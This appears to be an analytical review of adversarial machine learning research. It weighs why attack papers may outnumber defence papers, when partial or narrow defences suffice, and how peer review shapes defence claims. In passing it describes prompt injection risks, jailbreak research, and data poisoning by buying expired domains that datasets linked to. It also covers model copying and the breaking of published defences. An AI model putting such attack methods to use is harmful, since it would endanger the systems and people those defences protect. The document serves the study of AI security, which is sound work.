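A defence can also increase a risk it was not meant to address. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) survey such effects in *SoK* and report that adversarial training makes membership inference easier, which means finding out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. They think the main causes are overfitting and memorisation, since a defence that changes how much a model memorises also changes what an attacker can extract. *Amulet* (2025), a software library for testing these interactions, adds that adversarial training can worsen unfairness between groups, and that nobody has yet comprehensively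 evaluated the underlying factors.

Zhang argues that these conflicts make defence papers even harder to publish, because authors may have to show that their method doesn't weaken other protections. That could take a lot of work, since the eleven defences Duddu and colleagues started with already make 55 pairs. It seems reasonable to ask authors about one or two likely conflicts, but testing every pair is a separate research project.

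### Recovering from new attacks

Partial defences might also add up over time, if developers can repair a model each time somebody finds a new attack. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples*, argue that researchers should judge defences partly on whether models can be repaired in this way. They start from tests of defences meant to resist many kinds of attack, including unfamiliar ones, in which the best method kept only 3.30% accuracy on the worst attack.

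Dai and colleagues describe the attacks known to the attacker as a set that can only grow. Suppose a new attack appears at time $t'$. Write $M_t$ for the model in use at time $t$, $K_{\text{old}}$ and $K_{\text{new}}$ for the sets of attacks before and after the discovery, and $L$ for the model's error rate under a set of attacks. A defence is resilient if

$$L(M_{t'}, K_{\text{old}}) \le \delta_k, \qquad L(M_{t'}, K_{\text{new}}) \le \delta_u, \qquad L(M_{t'+\Delta t}, K_{\text{new}}) \le \delta_k,$$

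and if the model also stays accurate on ordinary inputs. Here $\delta_k$ is the tolerable error on familiar attacks, and $\delta_u$ is a looser limit for new ones. A developer might accept 20% errors on familiar attacks and 60% on a new one, provided that an update brings the figure back to 20% within a day.

Repairing a model quickly can prevent more harm than making it modestly more robust. Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts a day and a new method succeeds 60% of the time. If the repair takes a week, 42,000 attempts succeed. Lowering the success rate to 50% would reduce this to 35,000, but repairing the model in a day would reduce it to 6,000.

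However, it is unclear how to build such a defence. The developer may have only a few examples of the new attack, without the correct labels or the original inputs. If the model learns from what users send, attackers can feed it misleading examples. Training against a new attack can also make the model lose its resistance to old ones.

Dai and colleagues therefore suggest starting with an easier problem, which they call continual adaptive robustness. Here the developer eventually learns how the new attack works, perhaps from a published paper or an internal security team, and can generate labelled training examples. That removes the first two difficulties. Researchers still need a standard test, because a method may adapt more easily when attacks arrive in one order than in another. The test also has to account for the time each update takes.

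Resilience does not protect the first victims of a new attack. It also requires control over the deployed model, so a developer who has let people download the model cannot make them install an update.

### Whether 99% is a failing grade

The software developer Simon Willison, who writes about the security of language models, makes a strong objection to partial defences. *The Economist* had argued that AI engineers should build in redundancy, as Victorian engineers did because they couldn't trust the quality of their iron. In *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, Willison (2025) mostly agreed about building software on language models, but not about security. Victorian engineers had to allow for flawed iron, but not for an adversary searching for the weakest part of the bridge. In application security, "99% is a failing grade" because if 1% of attacks can get through, an attacker will find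 one of them.

Willison, in *100 percent*, uses SQL injection to answer the frequent reply that no security measure works 100% of the time. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form on a website. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the program's own commands separate from whatever the user typed. Used correctly, these queries stop every such attack, and if a programmer makes a mistake, fixing it restores full protection.

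Willison demands complete coverage only within a defence's scope. He does not fault parameterised queries for failing to protect against stolen passwords. His argument therefore supports narrow defences that work completely and counts against broad ones that mostly work. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, he says he is "deeply suspicious" of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks.

The trifecta in the title is the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. Willison recommends removing one of the three, usually the last. CaMeL, in which ordinary software checks each action against a policy, is based on similar reasoning. There is no obvious equivalent defence against jailbreaks, because the harmful output may be the answer itself.

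Developers who favour layers can accept much of this. Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two, which Willison (2025) covered in *New prompt injection papers*, an assistant working without supervision should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can reach sensitive systems or data, or it can change things or communicate with the outside world. Its developers describe the rule as a minimum bar for preventing the most severe consequences of prompt injection and do not claim that it is sufficient. Imperfect filters can then deal with some of the lesser harms that remain.

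Whether a partial defence is good enough depends on how many tries the attacker gets and how bad one success would be:

| Chance of success per try | Average successes in 1,000 tries | Chance of at least one success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 100 | almost 100% |
| 1% | 10 | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.01 | 1% |

If each success does a small amount of repairable harm, the middle column is the relevant one. If people are trying to make a shop's chatbot swear, lowering their success rate from 10% to 0.1% prevents 99% of the incidents, and the shop can apologise for the rest. Many of these people will also give up after a few tries. Layered filters are well worth having here, and a reviewer who dismissed them because a determined expert could still get through would be using the wrong standard.

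If one success is a disaster, the last column matters more, and Willison is right. An attacker who wants a company's customer database needs to steal it only once. The same hundredfold improvement lowers the risk from near certainty to 63%, and a defence with Willison's 1% failure rate barely lowers it. Testing is also a poor way to show that the rate is low enough. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, the output filter leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, but even if those attacks were independent, the true success rate could still be about 0.02%. At that rate, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would have about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once.

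Limiting the number of tries can make a partial defence adequate even when the stakes are high, provided the limit applies to the attacker and not just to the account. A four-digit PIN is easy to guess with unlimited tries, but a thief who gets only three has a 0.03% chance. Likewise, if a service permanently shuts out an attacker after 20 tries, a stack of filters that lets through 0.1% of attacks has about a 2% chance of being breached, whereas a single filter that lets through 10% has an 88% chance.

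## Why researchers may choose attack over defence

Even an imperfect defence can be worth having when attackers get only a few tries or each successful attack does little harm. But someone has to build it, and Zhang argues that AI security researchers have stronger incentives to write attack papers. This argument depends on three claims: researchers publish more attacks than defences, reviewers' standards are part of the reason, and AI systems are less secure as a result.

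### How many papers there are of each kind

Zhang collected 16 systematization papers, which are long surveys that organise existing research on a topic. These cited 644 different attack papers and 518 different defence papers, or 1.24 attacks per defence. Zhang also counted citations in other surveys, on subjects from deepfakes to speech recognition. Fifteen of these gave a usable ratio, and the average was 2.15 attacks per defence.

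The average ratio of 2.15 probably overstates the imbalance, because it weights every survey equally. A survey with 41 attacks and 8 defences pulls it up more than a much larger one with 110 and 30. Adding up the citations in all 15 surveys gives 627 attacks and 374 defences, a ratio of 1.68. Zhang's table also lists a survey of machine unlearning (making a model forget part of its training data) with 14 attacks and 68 defences, but gives no ratio for it. Including that survey lowers the combined ratio to 1.45.

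The 1.24 depends heavily on the choice of surveys. One of the 16, on evaluating black-box attacks, cites 172 attacks and 5 defences. Another, on certified robustness, cites 19 attacks and 162 defences. Zhang's table gives the citations survey by survey, before the removal of duplicates, so anyone can recompute the total without them:

| Surveys included | Attacks | Defences | Attacks per defence |
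| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 16, without duplicates | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |
| All 16, with duplicates | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
| Without the black-box attack survey | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| Without the certified robustness survey | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |
| Without either | 596 | 396 | 1.51 |

Attacks are ahead in every row, and 12 of the 16 surveys in the table cite more attacks than defences (Zhang's text says 11). But a survey's ratio depends largely on its subject. Zhang points out that the most attack-heavy surveys each cover one class of attack, and the defence-heavy ones mostly cover a type of defence. Two more defence surveys as long as the one on certified robustness would have put defences ahead overall.

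Some of the labels are debatable too. Zhang counts anti-facial-recognition tools as attacks because they defeat a recognition system, but someone who uses one to avoid surveillance would call it protection. Swapping the labels for that one survey, which has 48 attacks and 13 defences, would lower the 1.40 to 1.26.

A more basic problem is that these numbers count citations, not submissions or acceptances. Survey authors might cite a famous attack to explain why a problem matters and leave out a defence that later failed. Consistent with this, removing duplicates eliminated 18% of the attack entries but only 8% of the defence entries, so different surveys cite the same attacks more often than the same defences. Zhang's sample is also small compared with Carlini's list of papers in the area, which had 13,697 entries. A continuation hosted by Waseda University and compiled with an automatic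 classifier adds 2,806 from September 2025 to September 2026. Neither total separates attacks from defences.

A more direct count suggests that defence papers are instead in the majority. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) covers more than 400 papers from six leading machine-learning and computer-vision venues over three years. About 74% of the papers at the machine-learning venues dealt with defence, compared with 40% at the vision venues. According to the survey, the two groups of venues published papers on adversarial attacks and defences at almost the same rate, which would put defence at roughly 57% of the total.

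This fits poorly with Zhang's citations, which include 4.64 attack papers for every defence paper from CVPR, a leading vision conference. If 40% of papers at vision venues were about defence, there were at most 1.5 attack papers for each defence paper there. The periods differ, and so do the definitions, since Zhang also includes attacks on privacy, but citation counts could easily miss many published defences. Attack papers may well have outnumbered defence papers at security conferences, which the 2021 survey did not cover, but they probably did not at machine-learning conferences.

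### Whether reviewers are a cause

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that peer review gives researchers little motivation to improve defences. After so many defences had failed, they write, reviewers began to expect near-perfect protection, even against future attacks. Reviewers often suspect, without evidence, that the authors tested a defence badly, and the review period is too short for the authors to run enough new experiments to reassure them. If the paper is accepted, somebody may still break the defence later.

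Some researchers think reviewers are much easier on attack papers than on defence papers. Their example is a paper from the 2023 USENIX Security conference on attacking software that flags suspicious access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who hides an improper lookup among many other requests. The paper assumes that this person has full access to the detection model. Even in the version where the attacker knows only part of the access log, that part contains about 24,700 entries from one week. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day would observe about 140 entries in that time.

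It is a good example, but Eykholt and colleagues chose it to make their point, and they present no data on reviews. The suspicion they complain about was fairly reasonable. Re-tests had found masked gradients so often that a reviewer who doubted the next defence without specific evidence would probably have been right, although such doubt is hard on authors whose defences work.

If strict reviewing drove people away from defence, the effect should be easy to see at machine-learning conferences, since those were the reviewers Carlini complained about in 2020. Zhang's citations show the opposite pattern:

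| Where the cited papers appeared | Attacks per defence |
| --- | --- |
| Security venues overall | 2.10 (189 to 90) |
| USENIX Security; IEEE S&P; NDSS; ACM CCS | 3.50; 3.00; 2.33; 1.95 |
| AI venues overall | 1.12 (332 to 297) |
| ICLR; ICML; NeurIPS; AAAI | 0.95; 0.84; 0.82; 0.71 |
| CVPR; ICCV; ECCV (computer vision) | 4.64; 10.00; 17.00 |

(The last two ratios are whole numbers, so they may come from only one or two defence papers each.)

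Zhang infers from this that security conferences favour attacks and that general AI conferences are more open to defences. That may be true, but authors also choose where to send their work. A way to steal a commercial model suits a security audience and a new training method suits a machine-learning one, so the two kinds of conference could have different ratios even if all reviewers were equally strict. The survey on certified robustness probably also contributes to the difference. It supplies 162 of the defence citations, and *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* describes certified defences as one of the topics that stand out at machine-learning venues.

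Many researchers were still choosing defence around 2020. Carlini's estimate of 50 to 100 defence submissions per conference comes to 150 to 300 a year across ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. At that rate, the three conferences would need only two to four years to receive as many defence submissions as there are defence papers in Zhang's whole sample, though some would be resubmitted after rejection. High standards may have kept many of these papers out of the conferences without persuading their authors to work on attacks.

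A comparison of acceptance rates for attack and defence papers would be a better test, but nobody appears to have published one. Wang, Peng and colleagues came closest in *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021), where they grouped the 2,558 submissions to ICLR 2020 by the words in their titles, abstracts and keywords. Of the 99 groups, the one on black-box adversarial attacks had the highest acceptance rate, at 53.33%, compared with 26.5% for the conference as a whole.

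The 53.33% acceptance rate is weak evidence of favouritism towards attacks. It equals 8 in 15, so the group may have contained as few as 15 papers, and among 99 groups a small one can easily come out far above average by luck. The group may also include some papers about defending against black-box attacks, and Wang and colleagues give no matching figure for defences. Adversarial machine learning as a whole ranked 31st of the 99 groups, so its acceptance rate was between 27% and 32%, close to the average.

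Other studies of peer review don't settle the matter either. *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* (2020) breaks down the same year's decisions by topic, but puts attacks and defences in one category. In *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) analysed 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 and found that a paper's topic helps to predict acceptance even after accounting for its score. Among papers that scored about 5 in 2026, acceptance rates typically differed by about six percentage points between two topics. Xu and colleagues did not compare attacks with defences, but somebody could use the same public records to do so.

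Defence submissions might be worse on average than attack submissions, so even a large gap in acceptance rates would not prove that reviewers apply a higher standard to defences. The scores reviewers gave to defences that later survived strong re-tests would be more informative.

The standard probably also depends on who reviews the paper. Wang and colleagues found that at ICLR 2020, reviewers who rated themselves most experienced gave an average score of 3.68, compared with 4.73 from those who rated themselves least experienced. These figures cover papers on all subjects, but they are consistent with Carlini's worry about defences that no specialist reviews.

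### Other reasons to work on attacks

It is easier to find something new in attack research than in defence research. Zhang notes that every newly released model or interface gives attack researchers another target, and that showing one new way it fails is often enough for a paper. A defence paper has to show that its method keeps working when attackers adapt.

ICLR Blogposts' *do not write jailbreak papers* describes how this can lead researchers to keep inventing new fictional scenarios to wrap around harmful requests, although role-play is already known to work, and to report success rates a few percentage points higher than the last paper's. The post says defences should still be held to a high standard, and recommends that conferences accept jailbreak papers only if they reveal something new, such as a weakness in a supposedly robust defence. Some colleagues replied that even incremental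 papers bring people into the field and build up knowledge, and the post largely agrees.

Attack papers can also make their results look better than they are. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports that most jailbreak papers claim their jailbreaks are highly effective, often with success rates near 100%, and that substantial exaggeration is perhaps more common than not. It suggests that this happens because researchers have no standard, high-quality benchmark and have to create their own.

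Defences also often cost more than attacks. In a side-channel attack, for example, someone works out the details of a neural network from physical measurements of the chip that runs it. Zhang points out that a laboratory can do this with fairly accessible equipment, while stopping it may require a new chip design. A university is much better placed to carry out the attack than to design the chip.

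Attackers also have the advantage of going second. In Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, a 2025 interview, Carlini says he would struggle to write one attack that beat every possible defence, but he only has to beat the one in front of him and can study it for six months if necessary. He broke one defence from a top security conference in an hour or two. The order can be reversed in data poisoning, where an attacker plants corrupted examples online before the developer decides how to filter and train on them. If going second matters a lot, research on poisoning should contain relatively more defences. None of Zhang's surveys is specifically about poisoning, so they cannot show whether this is so.

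The imbalance between attack and defence research may be smaller than paper counts suggest, because some defence work is never published. A company has little reason to describe how it protects its models, while an outsider who gets past the protection can publish the attack.

Some researchers choose attack because they enjoy breaking things. In *Why I attack*, Carlini (2024) says he does it mainly because it is fun, and calls a defence "just a puzzle waiting to be solved". He also considers the work important, because people can't fix something if they don't know it is broken. He says he has co-authored more attacks on adversarial-example defences than the rest of the community combined, though in an interview he limits this claim to defences of image classifiers and says it was probably true as of about the previous year.

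This weakens the case that researchers are moving to attack in large numbers. If breaking other people's defences were an easy way to get published, Carlini should have had more competition. Zhang counts both new attacks on ordinary models and re-tests of published defences as attack papers, so the field could have too many new attacks and too few re-tests.

Re-testing can also be unpleasant. Carlini wrote his essay in response to Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, who had criticised him on a public Discord server with 15,000 members. Carlini had broken several defences from Zhao's research group, including Glaze, which adds noise to artists' pictures to stop others from training models on them.

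### Whether the imbalance makes AI less secure

Zhang considers two objections to the claim that the field needs more defence research. One is that researchers have to learn how systems fail before they can protect them, so a young field should favour attacks. Zhang accepts this for some subfields but not for adversarial examples, membership inference or model theft, where researchers have been cataloguing attacks for years. Zhang also argues that if the focus on attacks were only an early phase, the gap between attack and defence papers would have narrowed as the field matured, but it widened between 2017 and 2022.

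The argument about timing is weak, because Zhang's graph shows the number of attack and defence papers, not their ratio. Suppose a field grows from 12 attack papers and 10 defence papers a year to 120 and 100. The gap grows from 2 papers to 20, but the ratio stays the same.

The other objection is that the field already has defences and the hard part is getting people to use them. A defence may slow a system down, make it less accurate or require new hardware, and another paper won't fix that. Zhang largely concedes that adoption is the main obstacle in some areas. But if the useful work stays inside companies, other researchers cannot check it or build on it. Zhang therefore broadens the proposal from more defence papers to more "defensive capacity", which includes engineering, maintenance and secure hardware.

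Eykholt and colleagues give a reason to think that reviewers' expectations do some harm. They found that all 31 defences against adversarial examples in a widely available IBM software library either filter the model's inputs or change the model. A company that runs a model can also restrict access to it and watch for the unusual queries that attackers often need to make before an attack. If reviewers only give credit to defences that protect a model on its own, researchers have little reason to study these other measures, even though they may be cheaper and more effective.

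Attack papers can improve security directly. Carlini describes a project that showed how to corrupt the training data of image models for under $100 by buying expired web domains that popular datasets still linked to. The researchers warned the dataset owners, who added integrity checks before the paper came out. In another project, he and his colleagues copied part of a ChatGPT model for a few hundred dollars, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerability before they published.

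People also come to trust a defence through attempts to attack it. In the interview, Carlini says that everyone uses AES encryption because the whole community has spent 20 years trying to break it and largely failed. There might be many papers on attacking AES for a single defence, and this would be a good sign.

More defence papers would help only if the defences worked. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) write that outside researchers have bypassed over 50 defences published at top machine-learning venues, and that most defences proposed in the past decade contributed little measurable progress. The lack of defences that somebody has seriously tried to break is therefore a bigger problem than the lack of defence papers.

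### Authors who break their own defence

Researchers who have already chosen defence face a different incentive. Carlini pointed out in 2020 that someone who has spent six months building a defence has no reason to try hard to break it. If they break it, they have nothing to publish, because conferences rarely accept negative results.

Suppose the defence has a probability $p$ of being sound. If the authors test it weakly, it will look good either way, and a conference will accept the paper with probability $a$. If they test it properly, they can submit the paper only if the defence survives, and the conference will then accept it with probability $b$. Proper testing improves their chances of publication only if

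$$pb > a$$

If $a$ is 25% and $b$ is 50%, the authors should test properly only if they think the defence is more likely than not to be sound. With $p$ at 20%, proper testing would lower their chance of publication from 25% to 10%. These numbers are made up, but the re-tests of published defences suggest that $p$ was often low. If reviewers cannot tell a strong test from a weak one, $b$ is no higher than $a$, and proper testing never raises the authors' chance of publication.

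This can happen without dishonesty if an author stops testing a little too early. Carlini doesn't believe that authors plan bad evaluations to keep their papers from being rejected. Good evaluations take a lot of time, which is hard to find when nobody requires them and the best possible outcome is a negative result.

Reviewers can make the problem worse by demanding very high accuracy under attack, which gives authors a reason to use weak attacks because these produce the highest accuracy. They can make it better by demanding convincing evidence that the attacks were strong, which raises $b$ relative to $a$. The NeurIPS guidance on negative results might also help.

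### Who will re-test language-model defences

Authors have another reason to be careful, because other researchers may re-test their defence and a public break is embarrassing. Schwinn and colleagues predicted in February 2025 that outside re-testing would be a weaker check for language models than it had been for image classifiers. The models are expensive to run, automated attacks on them are inefficient, and adapting an attack to a particular defence takes a lot of human effort. Many researchers will therefore lack the resources or incentive to test other people's defences.

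In the interview, Carlini said that a thorough attack on an image classifier, with 1,000 steps, takes a minute or two, while GCG, the automated attack on language models, takes one or two hours. Running each attack 100 times in a row would take about two or three hours for the image classifier and 100 to 200 hours for GCG. The researcher may also have to start again several times while working out how to get around the defence.

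Commercial models are also hard to evaluate because outsiders cannot inspect them. In 2023, researchers found that attack strings developed on public models also worked on large commercial ones. Some companies soon updated their models to resist these strings. Schwinn and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot tell whether the models became more robust or the companies just hid the weakness. The companies also keep changing their models, so researchers repeating a test may not be able to get the version that the original paper used.

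The prediction looks somewhat too pessimistic so far, given the October 2025 re-test of twelve language-model defences and other large re-tests since. But the October study relied on a lot of computing power and a contest with human attackers, which a small university group would struggle to match. Schwinn and colleagues think academics are otherwise well suited to re-testing defences because, unlike companies that sell models or defences, they have no product to protect. If only a few well-funded teams can afford such studies, they will probably test the best-known defences first, and many of the others may remain unbroken only because nobody has tried to break them.

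## The argument for accepting narrow defences

If reviewers give authors a reason to claim too much, conferences could respond by accepting papers that claim less. Carlini made this case in 2020, in a brief aside to a post about breaking thirteen defences. Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. Reviewers accept a defence only if its authors claim that it works in all threat models, preferably with very high accuracy.
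2. Nearly all claims that broad are false.
3. Reviewing therefore favours papers with false claims.
4. Some defences with much more restricted threat models do what their authors claim, and a reviewer can check this.
5. Conferences should accept these papers, which would also encourage people to write more of them.

Rejecting narrow defences means waiting for one paper that solves everything, and Carlini doesn't expect anyone to write it. He would rather see people "do something incremental, well".

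The argument for accepting narrow defences depends on the condition that defenders may choose the threat model but not the attack. A company that counts its customers' queries can reasonably assume that an attacker gets at most 1,000 of them, but not that the attacker will use them to run a particular search algorithm. Without this condition, the argument would justify publishing almost any defence, because nearly all of them work against the attacks used to test them.

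The first step is the weakest. Carlini offers it as an impression, without figures, and it doesn't fit the literature if taken literally. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that well over fifty recent defence papers used almost the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only within a small $\ell_p$ budget. This threat model is already narrow, since the attacker may not crop the picture, rotate it or pick a different one. Reviewers evidently tolerate familiar restrictions. The complaint makes more sense if it is about less familiar ones, such as a limit on queries.

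The second step has better support, given how many published defences have failed. But many of them failed inside the customary narrow threat model, so a restricted claim can easily be false too. All that logic guarantees is that narrowing a claim never makes it less likely to be true. If a defence stops every attack in a set $A$, it also stops every attack in any smaller set $B$ inside it, so

$$P(\text{holds on } B) \ge P(\text{holds on } A).$$

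How much more likely narrow claims are to be true is an empirical question, and nobody appears to have measured it.

### How selection could produce false papers

An example with invented numbers shows how the third step could work. Suppose authors submit 80 defences with broad claims, 2 of them true, and 20 with narrow claims, 12 of them true. Reviewers catch three quarters of the false claims and accept every true paper of the kinds they will consider.

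If reviewers consider only broad claims, they accept the 2 true papers and a quarter of the 78 false ones (19.5 on average), so about 9% of the accepted papers are true. If they consider narrow claims as well, they also accept 12 true narrow papers and 2 false ones, which raises the share to about 39%.

| What happens (all numbers invented) | True papers accepted | False papers accepted | Share true |
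| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers consider only broad claims | 2 | 19.5 | 9% |
| Reviewers consider both kinds | 14 | 21.5 | 39% |
| Both kinds, and 40 authors of false broad claims narrow them | 38 | 15.5 | 71% |
| Both kinds, and authors add 200 trivial true claims | 214 | 21.5 | 91% |

Accepting narrow papers raises the share of accepted papers that are true because it adds 12 true papers that reviewers previously turned away. The number of false papers also rises slightly in the second row. To reach the same share through stricter reviewing alone, reviewers would have to catch about 96% of the false broad claims. Even a 75% catch rate may be generous, given that a top security conference accepted Sabre, which Carlini broke by changing one line of code.

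The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that 60% of narrow claims are true, compared with 2.5% of broad ones. If narrow claims were true as rarely as broad ones, accepting them would leave the share of true papers at 9%. How well reviewers check narrow claims matters much less. They might check them less reliably than broad claims, because nobody has written standard attacks for an unfamiliar threat model. But if they caught only a quarter of the false narrow claims, the share would still be about 35%.

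Authors would also change what they submit. In the third row, 40 authors with false broad claims narrow them, and 60% of the narrowed claims are true. This is the response Carlini hopes for. In the last row, authors submit 200 extra papers with claims too trivial to be false, such as robustness to changing one pixel by one step. The share of papers with true claims rises to 91%, but at most 14 of the 236 or so accepted papers, about 6%, contain a result worth knowing, a smaller share than the conference started with. Reviewers would therefore still have to judge whether a true claim matters.

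### Threat models drawn to fit the defence

Authors who may choose their own threat model can choose one that suits their defence. The clearest abuse is to assume a "zero-knowledge" attacker, who doesn't know that the defence exists. Limiting the attacker's knowledge this way lets authors choose the attack in practice, since an attacker unaware of the defence will use a standard method against it. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying such an attacker and call resisting one an "absolute bare-minimum".

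Gilmer and colleagues describe a legitimate kind of narrow defence, which they call reactive. An email provider sees the spam that arrives today and can train a filter to recognise it. Because the attacker has moved first, the defender faces a fixed collection of messages, and learning to spot them is much easier than resisting every possible response. Some of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017 might have had merit as reactive defences, but most of their inventors hadn't said whether they were meant to be reactive. A reactive claim needs evidence that the attack is already in use, which would have been hard to find for adversarial pictures of handwritten digits.

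Authors can also pick the limit after seeing the results. If a defence withstands $\ell_2$ changes up to 1.0 but fails at 1.1, they can set the limit in their threat model at 1.0. The claim is true, but readers may assume that 1.0 was a meaningful limit. The remedy is to report results beyond the limit too. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the attack's success rate against the budget until the attack always succeeds. Attack papers have the same problem. Zhang reports that one survey found cherry-picked threat models, among other faults, in research on black-box attacks.

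### Toy problems with no real attacker

A narrow claim can be true, carefully tested and still irrelevant to security. Gilmer and colleagues make this objection to most of the defence literature of the time. They sorted attackers by what they may submit:

- a picture that people cannot distinguish from a given original;
- any altered version that preserves the original's content;
- anything that doesn't look suspicious;
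- anything that carries a certain payload, such as an advertisement or a working virus;
- anything at all.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" finds realistic examples for every kind of attacker it considers except those limited to tiny changes. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to get past copyright software, but viewers will tolerate cropping or a strange border. A thief with a stolen phone can show its face recognition system anything. The usual example for tiny changes was a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car, but an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down without knowing anything about machine learning.

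Gilmer and colleagues also tested the leading defence for MNIST, which nobody had broken within its $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3. They ignored the budget and changed only background pixels, which left the digit readable, and the model's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a random straight line across the picture also fooled the model, usually after about six attempts.

An attacker may not need to alter any pictures. In the test set attack, someone submits ordinary pictures until the model gets one wrong. Defences that lower accuracy on unaltered pictures make this easier. The leading robust model for CIFAR-10 mislabels about 6% of them and the best non-robust model about 0.5%, so the attacker would need about 16 tries on average against the first and 200 against the second.

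They therefore ask anyone who cites security as a reason for studying a set of rules to give at least one convincing example of a system and an attacker that the rules apply to.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, partly disagreed in the paper itself. He thinks the number of errors usually matters less to security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. A known formula for altering pictures will fool most undefended models repeatedly, whereas an occasional mistake on an ordinary picture is harder to exploit. He also considers work on small changes useful basic research when it reveals something fundamental about neural networks.

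The usual argument for $\ell_p$ budgets is that a model which fails within them will also fail against realistic attackers. This holds for an attacker who can compute gradients, because the tiny changes are among that attacker's options. It is less relevant to someone who just draws lines on pictures and would never find the tiny changes. Goodfellow and two colleagues also intended the $\ell_p$ problem as a toy problem whose solution would generalise, but according to Gilmer and colleagues, the best methods essentially optimise the $\ell_p$ measure directly and seem not to help in other threat models.

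Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, ask when a company should pay for a robust model at all. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust model does as well on attacks as on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, and training costs nothing extra, robustness pays only when

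$$z < pA.$$

If the company's model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, a defence is worth using only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. The leading robust CIFAR-10 model is about 5.8 points less accurate than the best ordinary one, so attacks would have to make up at least about 6% of inputs to justify using it. But if a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, that threshold falls to about 0.06% of inputs. The decision therefore depends heavily on what the attacker stands to gain, and the same narrow defence could be useless to a photo app but valuable to a bank.

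Raff and colleagues also rate how realistic different attackers are for an average company. They consider attempts to fool a deployed model realistic when the attacker has little or partial access, but impractical with full access, because someone who knows everything about a company's model and data probably has easier ways to do harm. These ratings are their own judgement, and they make an exception for antivirus software, which runs on customers' computers, where attackers can take it apart. In one case, they found strings of text that made a detector treat malicious files as harmless, and a robust model was one of the few remedies.

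These two papers suggest that the usual threat model is unrealistic because it gives the attacker full access to the model but permits only tiny changes to the input, while many real attackers have little access and can submit whatever they like. This is a good objection to a defence that promises security against tiny changes, but a much weaker one to a defence that limits the attacker's access, such as a detector for suspicious sequences of queries. It may even be a reason to publish the second kind of defence.

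### False reassurance

People may rely on a narrow defence without knowing how narrow it is. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit and Hong, 2021) examined two tools, Fawkes and LowKey, that people use to alter their photographs before posting them online. A face recognition system trained on the altered photographs is supposed to misidentify those people in later, unaltered ones. Fawkes had more than 500,000 downloads.

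Users alter a photograph once, but the alteration has to fool every future system. A company that has collected the photographs can wait for computer vision to improve. If it can run the tool itself, it can also train a model that resists the alterations. Carlini makes the same objection to Glaze, a tool that adds noise to artists' pictures. Once someone finds an attack, it works on everything artists have already published, and a later version of the tool cannot repair those copies.

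The Glaze team replied that virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters are imperfect but still very useful. Artists suffer harm every day, so a tool can help a lot even if somebody eventually breaks it. The team also disputed how effective the attack is. It adds random noise to a picture and uses an image generator to fill in what is missing, which removes Glaze's changes but also destroys details of the artist's style, especially in textured work.

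The comparison with spam filters is only partly convincing. If a filter fails, the provider can update it before the next spam arrives. An artist can treat a picture again, but anyone who downloaded it last year still has a copy with the old protection. Temporary protection is still worth having if most people who copy an artist's style won't wait for an attack that breaks it, or if the artist mainly cares about this year's commissions.

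The risk of false reassurance is a reason to label such tools carefully, but not much of a reason to prefer broad claims, which would reassure people even more and are mostly false. An accurate label would say that the tool may work against today's systems and that nobody can withdraw a picture if the tool stops working, and it would probably reduce downloads.

### A flood of small papers

Small results take up reviewers' time, which is already scarce at conferences. Zhang notes that a surprising vulnerability is often easier to present and evaluate than "incremental hardening". Zhang also considers the worry that more defence research could produce premature, weak or misleading defences.

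How much a series of narrow defences contributes depends on whether the papers share a threat model. Twenty papers that each add one percentage point of robust accuracy at the same budget can amount to real progress, because researchers can compare them directly and build on the best. If each paper used a different threat model, their claims might all be true but impossible to compare. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that the easily measured rules shared by the many $\ell_p$ papers helped people follow up on earlier work, but think that researchers kept applying those rules where they didn't belong. An author who introduces a new threat model should therefore give readers more explanation than one who makes a small improvement under an established model.

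### Security and scientific understanding

Part of the dispute over toy problems comes from judging two kinds of paper by the same standard. Rando and colleagues give two good reasons to do research in adversarial machine learning: to study real-world security weaknesses and to advance scientific understanding. They want authors to state which reason applies and others to evaluate the paper accordingly.

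A paper about real-world security may deal with a vague problem. Showing that people can make a chatbot produce harmful text is useful even if nobody can define "harmful" precisely, provided the potential harm is clear and immediate. For scientific understanding, Rando and colleagues recommend formal problems that are small enough to study rigorously, as the $\ell_p$ problem was. So the knocked-over stop sign is a good objection to a paper that claims to make cars safer, but not to one about why neural networks react so strongly to tiny changes. Raff and colleagues similarly defend laboratory threat models as a way to find out what models learn and why, but doubt that this work will help deployed systems much.

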